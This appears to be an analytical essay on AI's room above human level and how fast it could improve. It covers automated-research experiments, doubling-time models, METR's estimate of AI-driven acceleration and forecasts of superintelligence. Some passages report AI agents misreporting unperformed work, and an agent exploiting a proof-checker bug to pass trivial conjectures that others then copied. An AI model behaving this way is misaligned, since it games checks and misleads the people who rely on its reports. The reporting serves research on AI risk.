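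Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the Chinese version of a report from *Nature*, gives the scores as two and one out of six. The system, which used Claude Opus 4.8, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a plausible review of earlier work. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, and when its method failed, it kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little instead of going back. It also left much of its time and computing power unused. Some outside experts blamed the software around the model and thought stricter controls would fix part of the problem.

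A larger test produced similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine AI agents write follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Scientists at American national laboratories set the conditions each paper had to meet. Meeting every condition is a demanding standard, and none of the 135 papers did. But 114 also failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. A model might behave this way if its training had rewarded papers for looking finished.

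Easy grading isn't always enough, though. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. Anyone can measure whether a new method works, yet the best attempts achieved only 15 percent of the published method's improvement. One likely reason is that testing a training method requires training a model, which takes far more computation than rejecting a faulty proof, so the agents could try far fewer ideas.

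Choosing a good question may be harder still. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI's research proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. The paper also mentions an analysis that points the other way, which found that AI's ability to direct its own experiments had doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeded that of human experts.

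Automatic checks can fail too. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, while some tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. Stronger AIs are more likely to find such gaps, and it is harder for people to notice when they do.

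### Which ceilings survive

Learning from human work no longer holds AI at human level in fields where a machine can easily check its own work. The shortage of data also matters less in those fields, because a model can make new problems and learn from its successes. The shortage remains a serious limit in fields such as cosmology, where nobody can create more observations by running a computer for longer.

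AlphaZero and the Unique Games proof are hard to reconcile with the broad form of the abstraction barrier, the claim that computation can never produce a new idea. A narrower form could still be true, because people had already turned both problems into symbols. It is not yet known whether a language model could look at unfamiliar measurements and arrive at something like the concept of force.

The limit set by human judgment has the most evidence, but it is higher than human ability. People can often recognize a better answer than they could have produced, just as someone who couldn't design a bridge can see that it carries traffic. Training on human judgments can therefore take a model past the best people, until the judges can no longer tell which of two answers is better. The experiments also tested particular models with particular software, and Claude Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's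 best model by the time Kapoor and colleagues described their chasm in November.

Even when experts can't judge a piece of work directly, they may eventually be able to judge it by its results, such as whether a drug cures patients or a business makes money. AI could learn from such results without anyone understanding how it achieved them, but it would have to wait months or years for each one, whereas AlphaZero could finish a game in seconds.

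## How fast could AI improve after passing the best humans?

We can't tell how quickly AI will improve just from how much room there is above human level. An AI that has just passed the best humans might make the same vast improvement in under three years or in more than 150, depending on whether each advance makes the next one come more quickly or more slowly.

Suppose that the AI's capability first doubles in 6 months. If each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, the second takes 4.8 months, the third 3.8, and n doublings take

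6 × (1 − 0.8^n) / (1 − 0.8) months

If AI's first doubling in capability takes six months and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, take about 27 months. Twenty doublings, or a millionfold gain, take about 30 months. But if each doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the last, ten take about 17 years and twenty take about 171. These numbers are only illustrative, and "twice as capable" has no agreed meaning for a mind. Researchers usually apply such calculations to effective compute or to the efficiency of AI software, which they can at least estimate.

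The two cases look much alike at the start. The first two doublings take 10.8 months in the faster case and 13.5 in the slower one, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. But the tenth doubling takes 24 days in the faster case and nearly four years in the slower one.

### What makes each doubling shorter or longer

Recursive self-improvement shortens the doubling time. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways it could work. AI could write better code and design better chips for its successors. It could produce solutions, tools and simulations that its successors learn from. Groups of AIs could also specialize, which would save resources that could be used to run more AIs. Weak versions already exist. Programs tune the settings of training runs and help engineers lay out chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports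 that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development.

Harder research lengthens the doublings. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further gain takes more work than the last.

Economists put both forces into one equation when they model research:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

For AI, A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing. R is the research effort to improve it. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly progress gets harder as the software improves, and c is a constant that sets the units.

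Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β)

The returns parameter is r = λ/β. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, because each gain speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. In this case λ is larger than β, so the exponent is positive. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, the software improves at a steady exponential rate.

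The parameter also determines the ratio between doublings. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. With λ = 1, a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an r of about 1.47, and a ratio of 1.25 to about 0.76. If the first doubling takes 6 months, other values of r give the following times:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
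|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 15 months | 15 months |
| 1.47 | 0.8 | 27 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years | 4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.76 | 1.25 | 17 years | 171 years |
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 9,000 years | 290 million years |

Halving r from about 1.5 to about 0.75 lengthens the time from two and a half years to 171 years, so an estimate of r has to be quite precise to be much use for predicting the time.

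For any r above 1, the equation also implies that growth becomes infinite at a definite date, which for the 0.8 ratio is 30 months after the start. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Real growth can't become infinite, and Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to bend the curve into an S long before that date, though they don't know at what point.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Genewein and colleagues estimate tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. They call this estimate conservative. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a 2025 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues of about six times. With that figure, and the same growth in hardware and spending, effective compute would grow more than twentyfold a year.

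If the stock of chips stayed fixed, only the algorithms would improve. Their efficiency doubles in seven and a half months if it grows threefold a year, and in just over four and a half months if it grows sixfold. The 6-month doubling time in the example is therefore realistic for software at today's pace.

Kaplan, who has access to one company's internal figures, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. If so, AI could keep improving quickly even if the supply of chips stopped growing. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers need chips to find out which algorithms work, so a company that gets most of its progress from better algorithms could still find far fewer of them with half the chips.

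### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best evidence about the feedback loop comes from inside Anthropic. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

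The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's share of the acceleration would by itself raise the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. They converted METR's figures rather than making a second measurement, and their estimate is about 80 percent of a doubling on a ratio scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). The result surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up this large by November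 a chance of under 4 percent.

Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 or 2 requires a much larger speed-up in the researchers' work. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, so that effective compute grows 24-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years' growth, a factor of 24 × 24 = 576, into one year. If training compute still grows only fourfold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 144-fold. At the old pace that would have taken almost 2.8 years, so algorithmic progress has to be about 2.8 times as fast.

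Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI doesn't directly give them more of it. If labor and experiments matter equally, and one can partly make up for the other, speeding up algorithmic progress by some factor requires multiplying labor by the square of that factor. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 for algorithms therefore becomes 4 to 9 for labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that the speed-up in labor must by now be about tenfold, as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, which gives her guess some support, although people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

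Reasoning training could explain the recent speed-up without a feedback loop. In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. No one credits AI research assistants with that change, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because the company got the benefit of reasoning training later. Each company's pace has therefore doubled once, and the best models overall are not improving four times as fast as they did at first.

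METR's remark about late 2025 is consistent with a late gain from one training method having started the acceleration, but not with that gain being the main reason it continues. Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for favoring AI assistance as the explanation. A late gain from one training method should leave Anthropic on a new, steady trend, whereas a working feedback loop with r above 1 should keep making the trend steeper.

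### Estimates of r and of the limits of software

Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might arrive, has tried to estimate r. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued there in 2025 that the feedback from automated research could plausibly outweigh diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden then used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The table above has a row for each of these values. Across this range, automated research could produce anything from an explosion within months to hardly any progress.

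Researchers estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the effort that went into it. If efficiency doubled 1.2 times while effort doubled once, r was 1.2. Both growth rates are hard to measure, and estimates of efficiency growth may be too high.

Many new algorithms help large models much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations. A year later it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the better model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used the new algorithms with only 10^25 operations, the old ones might have needed just 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. The smaller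 gain is the relevant one for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, because companies couldn't triple their training compute in a year.

Davidson thinks this is probably not a significant drag, since companies are likely to measure their progress every few months, when compute has had little time to grow. But that is a guess about what companies do. In his own example, the correction reduces the yearly gain from 3.3 to 2.5, which is about 24 percent less growth on a logarithmic scale. That would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, and the model would then predict that progress slows down. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the numbers that would settle the question.

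Forethought's model also requires an estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The room above human level directly affects such calculations only through this estimate. Davidson and Houlden put the distance at roughly 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency, using the human brain's efficiency at learning as a reference point. To estimate the room beyond the brain, Davidson interviewed people about possible improvements and asked how large each might be. In the discussion under the paper, he calls these estimates "especially speculative" and says that a much wider range would be fair. A wider range would make the most dramatic explosions more likely.

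The difference between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude has little effect on the dates. Six orders of magnitude is about twenty doublings, and sixteen is about 53. If each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, the extra 33 doublings take about ten days. If each takes 1.25 times as long, they take more than 270,000 years, which is too long for the extra room to matter.

In practice, returns would probably shrink gradually as software approached its limit. A more distant limit could then keep r above 1 for longer, so the amount of room could have some effect on speed. But we can't tell whether r starts above 1 just from knowing that the limit is far away.

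Davidson and Houlden combined their ranges and guessed there was about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress in the same time. Three years of progress at the recent pace is about 42 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a little less than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2.

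### Does research get harder too quickly?

The philosopher David Thorstad argued against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks that AI improving at an accelerating rate for a long time is a very strong claim, and that its supporters haven't given strong enough evidence for it. Growth usually slows as good ideas become harder to find and some necessary input runs short. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

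Thorstad's objection is a good one against the idea that growth will continue until AI reaches the limits of physics, but it is weaker against a short burst of growth. At the recent rate of tenfold a year, effective compute would double ten times in about three years. An AI that started level with the best humans might be far ahead of them by then, even if progress stalled afterward.

Research has been getting harder for decades in many fields. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. AI research may also slow down as it gets harder, but the trend in other fields doesn't establish that it will.

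But the same figures give a high value of r. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings. Over those roughly four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times. Each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of the result, so r was about 5. If chips had been able to do chip research, progress would have accelerated even though the work became much harder, because the results grew faster than the difficulty.

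Evidence from the economy as a whole suggests the opposite. According to Bloom and colleagues, American research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, which is over four doublings, while productivity has doubled perhaps twice. That makes r about 0.4 or 0.5. AI software has behaved more like chips so far, but its history is short, and its researchers have had rapidly growing computing power to help them.

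### Chips for experiments

That computing power may be the most serious problem for the simple model, which assumes that research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Take Cotra's assumption that labor and computing for experiments matter equally:

R = √(labor × experiment compute)

If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles the labor but multiplies R by only 1.4. This halves the feedback, so r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. At Forethought's middle value of 1.2, progress would slow down.

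However, better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the computing, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that kind. If this were true of every experiment, the threshold would return to 1. But it won't be true of full-scale tests, because the largest model a company can train uses all the company's chips, however efficient the software is. The threshold is probably somewhere in between, depending on how much researchers can learn from small models.

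In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) uses Anthropic's experience to reassess the feedback loop, which he divides into three stages: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate gain in ability brought a large gain in useful labor. He thinks the third is a little stronger.

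A shortage of chips would show up in the second. Some economists hold that speeding up one input to research does almost nothing if the other doesn't keep pace. At Anthropic, only labor has sped up, and progress has still roughly doubled, which Davidson thinks rules out the strongest version of this view. Chips could still become the limit later, as labor speeds up further. Davidson always thought this version the most plausible, and he concludes that the loop "still could go either way". Even without further acceleration, he expects complete automation of AI research to make progress two or three times as fast. In the doubling example, that would cut the first six months to two or three.

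METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the conclusion but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The finding also covers only a year, which is barely enough time for the second doubling in the example with a ratio of 0.8.

Training takes time too. The twentieth doubling in that example lasts less than three days, while companies typically spend weeks or months training a leading model. They can make training runs shorter, and in the meantime they can improve a finished model with more reinforcement learning or better tools. But the doublings must stop getting shorter at some point, probably well before the twentieth.

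### Waiting for the physical world

Physical tests and construction slow the pace of AI improvement. Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed have to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results. Some of those experiments involve the physical world, and better chips have to be manufactured.

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops. AI could improve AI software, design better chips, and help build more factories and the machines inside them. Software can in principle improve without waiting for the other two loops, which depend on hardware. If the software loop runs out of chips for experiments, or software reaches its limits, further progress has to come from the two hardware loops.

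In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) asks how many years of technological progress, at the old human pace, AI would achieve each year once it could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. She describes two views, which differ mainly in how much physical work would limit progress. On the fast view, AI that improves AI software becomes vastly superhuman within months, then needs only months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, this feedback loop accelerates only once machines also do the physical work of making chips and supplying power. Technology still changes beyond recognition, but over several years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect neither, and think that automated science would speed up progress modestly or merely keep it from stagnating.

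Genewein and colleagues think that self-improvement could also fail for lack of good tests. An AI that redesigns its successor has to know whether the successor is better, and nobody has a test of general ability that remains reliable far above human level. If developers used an unreliable test, many rounds of improvement could produce an AI that excels at the test but is little better at anything else. Developers could instead judge each successor by its results in the world, but that would again limit the feedback loop to the pace of physical tests.

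## Does room above human level mean superintelligence will come soon?

In *How Smart Are Humans?*, Joar Skalse disputes the argument that AI should quickly leave us far behind because the range of possible intelligence is very wide, humans are unlikely to be at the top, and there is no reason for progress to slow down around human level. He doubts the evidence for the wide range, but even a wide range wouldn't imply that AI will leave us behind quickly. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares AI to a train that might not even slow down at "Humanville Station". To predict when that train will reach the next city, we also need to know how far away the city is and how fast the train is going.

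### Two waiting times

The wait for superintelligence has two parts:

time to ASI = time to human-level AI research + time from there to ASI

We can divide the wait for superintelligence into the time before and after human-level AI research, the point at which AI can do the work of the best human AI researchers. This division is useful because from then on AI can improve without their help.

How much better than people AI could eventually become makes no difference to how soon it reaches human level. Until then, everything it still has to learn is something people can already do, such as noticing that a research project has gone wrong and starting again.

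In the second part, room above human level affects whether superintelligence ever comes. If AI hit a ceiling just above the best humans, superintelligence would never come. Without that ceiling, superintelligence should come eventually if developers keep working on it, but that could take a year or a century, as the doubling example showed.

Room above human level also matters indirectly, because a fast feedback loop needs it. Skalse points out in the discussion under his post that AI can improve itself dramatically on fixed hardware only if the first such systems are very far from the best possible algorithms. So anyone who expects a software explosion has to assume plenty of room for better software. If machines could surpass us only by using more chips, there would be a great deal of room above human level but no software explosion.

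### What certainty about the room is worth

A made-up example shows how much the argument should change a forecast. Suppose someone gives a 0.6 chance that AI will reach human-level research within the next few years. If it does, they give a 0.9 chance that there is no ceiling there. If there is none, they give a 0.5 chance that progress will then be fast enough to produce superintelligence before five years are up. The chance of superintelligence within five years is

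0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27

Now suppose the argument convinces them completely that there is no ceiling. The 0.9 becomes 1, and the result rises only to 0.30.

Someone else agrees about the other two numbers but is fairly sure that AI will get stuck near human level. They give only a 0.2 chance that there is no ceiling, so their overall estimate starts at 0.06. If they find the same argument just as convincing, their estimate rises fivefold to 0.30. The argument should therefore raise the estimates of people who expected a ceiling, but hardly anyone else's.

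Evidence about the other two numbers can change the first person's forecast much more. If a new result raised the chance of human-level research from 0.6 to 0.9, the forecast would rise from 0.27 to about 0.41. If it instead raised the chance of fast progress afterward from 0.5 to 0.8, the forecast would rise to about 0.43.

A defender of the argument could fairly object that the three numbers are connected. If software can improve enormously, the feedback loop can continue for longer, so the chance of fast progress should be higher. If that chance rose from 0.5 to 0.6, complete certainty about the room would bring the forecast to 0.36. But at least half of that gain would come from a claim about the feedback loop, which needs its own evidence.

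The argument raises the chance of superintelligence more over longer periods. Over a century, the same person might give 0.95 to human-level research, 0.9 to the absence of a ceiling and 0.95 to fast enough progress, which multiply to 0.81. Becoming certain that there is room above human level would add nine percentage points, compared with three over five years. For the person who expected a ceiling, it would raise the chance from 0.18 to 0.90. Room above human level is therefore a good reason to think that superintelligence will come eventually, if nobody prevents it.

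### Aeroplanes and starships

Engineers have often surpassed nature. In 1903, the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour through the air, less than half the top speed of a common swift. By 1912, the fastest aeroplanes could fly at 100. In 1923, a racing plane reached 267, which is faster than a peregrine falcon in a dive. The top speed of birds was not a barrier for aircraft, which passed it in two decades.

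Today's airliners are no faster than the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958 and cruised at nearly 600 miles an hour. Concorde flew at more than twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a great deal of fuel per passenger, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. So airliner speeds levelled off at more than eight times the swift's speed and far below what physics allows, mainly because of cost and law.

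Travel to the stars has even more room. Light travels nearly 18,000 times faster than Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system at about 38,000 miles an hour. At Voyager's speed, the trip to the nearest star would take about 75,000 years. A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light could get there in 42 years, and no law of physics forbids one. But if it weighed 1,000 tonnes, its energy of motion would be

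½ × 10^6 kg × (3 × 10^7 m/s)² = 4.5 × 10^20 joules

or about nine months of the whole world's energy use, even if none were wasted and the ship never slowed down. Engineers launched Voyager in 1977, and nothing is leaving the solar system faster today.

The two cases differ in whether small improvements were useful, not in how much room there was. Aircraft engineers could make progress in small steps, and racers, air forces and airlines paid for each one because a slightly faster aeroplane was useful straight away. A starship has no such customers along the way, because even a probe ten times faster than Voyager would need 7,500 years to reach the nearest star.

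In this respect, AI is much more like early flight. It has already passed the best people at some tasks, and developers can sell each improvement. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense also only has to greatly exceed people, not approach the limits of physics, so it is more like a fast aeroplane than a starship. The starship comparison better fits the far end of Yudkowsky's scale, where he expected to find planet-sized computers.

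AI could still level off, as the speed of airliners did. If most customers are happy with a cheap model that is good enough, developers may find that a much more intelligent one doesn't pay. But unlike a faster aeroplane, a better AI may help to design its successor. Developers would then want better models for their own use, which could keep AI improving long after most customers had stopped asking for more.

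The comparison with birds also depends on choosing speed as the measure. A swift can stay in the air for ten months, and a sparrow can land on a twig. More than a century after the Wright brothers, no aircraft can do everything a bird can. Superintelligence has to outperform humans in virtually every cognitive field, which is a harder test than outperforming birds in speed alone.

### Forecasts that rely on automated research

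The earliest dates come from people who expect AI to take over AI research soon. The AI Futures Project's forecast is mainly about a "superhuman AI researcher", which Lifland and colleagues define roughly as an AI researcher so good that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones working without AI. They all expect this in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, though an AI can be better than the experts without greatly exceeding them.

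They estimated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
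| Run the group's full model and keep the runs that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up | February 2027 |

The five dates are close together, but they are not independent evidence. They rely heavily on what METR and Anthropic have reported about one company, and the first method is a simplified version of the last. When Lifland and colleagues also required the full model to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, it gave later dates.

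The group's forecasts have also moved considerably. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. The group later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had become only slightly earlier. Since METR's assessment came out, the group has put the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. It was right to revise its forecasts when the evidence changed, but another assessment like METR's could move the dates back again.

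None of the methods for estimating when the superhuman researcher will arrive uses the room above human level. That room matters only afterward, when AI has to surpass the best experts.

Dwarkesh Patel, who often interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gives a different reason for changing his mind. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He calls this superintelligence, although Bostrom's definition requires more.

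Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. But Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because companies want anything that makes training more efficient and don't care much about theory. He mentions a researcher friend, Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, an AI that keeps combining existing ideas could find a lot that people have missed.

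In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel discusses Cindy Wu's objection that someone first has to define progress in a way that AI can't game. He replies that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. These measures are sensible, but being able to measure success isn't always enough, as Owen and Bye found when AI agents fell far short of a published training method.

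Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made in the about six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He assumes that AI won't stop at human level, and bases his early date for superintelligence on how soon AI will do research and how fast it will then improve.

The same is true of his most prominent opponent, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil discussed the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation presumably includes physical work, so we can't compare this date directly with the AI Futures Project's dates for AI researchers.

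Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about whether AI can improve itself by many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips, so that something like ten years of progress happens in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence for it is too weak. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. Erdil disputes the last number in the example (the 0.5) and does not argue that intelligence has a limit near human level, so proving to him that there is unlimited room would barely narrow their disagreement.

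Comparing only Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates exaggerates their disagreement. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and Erdil's median for full automation is thirteen years later. But Erdil gives about a one in five chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and both think society needs a plan for it. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth may be exponential or faster, uncertainty widens so quickly that a median may be of little use for decisions.

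Other forecasts are about power. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). That forecast depends partly on how well people defend themselves, as well as on how intelligent the AI is.

Kapoor and colleagues give no date. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they are mostly interested in when it will transform society, and they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine that. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so they ask how trials could become faster. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that AI is "normal" in the way electricity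 and the internet are.

Their view is compatible with any amount of room above human level, because a drug trial takes just as long however intelligent its designer is. It is also compatible with superintelligence arriving early and its effects taking decades to spread. Their doubts about the arrival of superintelligence itself come from experiments in which AI agents failed at open-ended research. Those experiments are evidence about how long superintelligence will take to arrive, and they plan to repeat them regularly with better models.

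### What the surveys are dating

Surveys of researchers give much later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the latest large survey, as of early 2026, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. But the respondents put "full automation of labor" at 2116.

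*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the two dates differ because full automation also requires employers to adopt the technology. However, the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so the two dates should be about the same. The 69-year gap suggests that the question's wording greatly affected the answers and that neither date deserves much trust. The survey also dates from October 2023, about a year before the first reasoning models.

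An earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), found that the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The experts expected superintelligence to follow within another 30 years, so they evidently didn't think that room above human level meant it would follow immediately.

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published newer answers from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark while the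 survey was still open, so some of the panel may have answered using older results.

This panel has underestimated the pace of AI progress before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one version of the test, a level the median expert had expected to take about five years. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

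Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found the same pattern more widely. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. Those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to eighteen months.

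This is a reason to move the survey dates earlier, but we can't infer from it how much earlier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups agreed fairly closely about the next year's benchmarks but disagreed by decades about what would follow, so we can't use the accuracy of their short-term predictions to determine which group is right.

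Survey results also depend on who answers. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters in the previous round, which covered 2025, gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. That is 17 years earlier than the median in the large researcher survey. People who choose to fill in a survey about AI forecasting probably take early dates seriously to begin with.

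An early date is less controversial when the standard is far below superintelligence, such as work that an employer would barely accept. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's attempts at thousands of text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the spring of 2024 to over 70 percent by the autumn of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will do most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030.

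Most of these dates are for AI that matches people or does a fixed set of tasks, so room above human level can't directly affect them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that relates more closely to the wait between human-level AI and superintelligence. The study asked whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two, which means tripling the pace. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a 20 percent chance and superforecasters gave it 8 percent. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18 percent when they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects. METR later estimated a doubling of the pace at Anthropic. If that is right, the company would be part of the way to a tripling.

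### Slowing down on purpose

The AI Futures Project's dates and Christiano's both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A forecast of what will actually happen has to drop that assumption. In the five-year example, suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to push superintelligence past the deadline. The forecast falls from 0.27 to

0.27 × 0.7 ≈ 0.19

That is a loss of eight percentage points, while certainty about the room gained only three.

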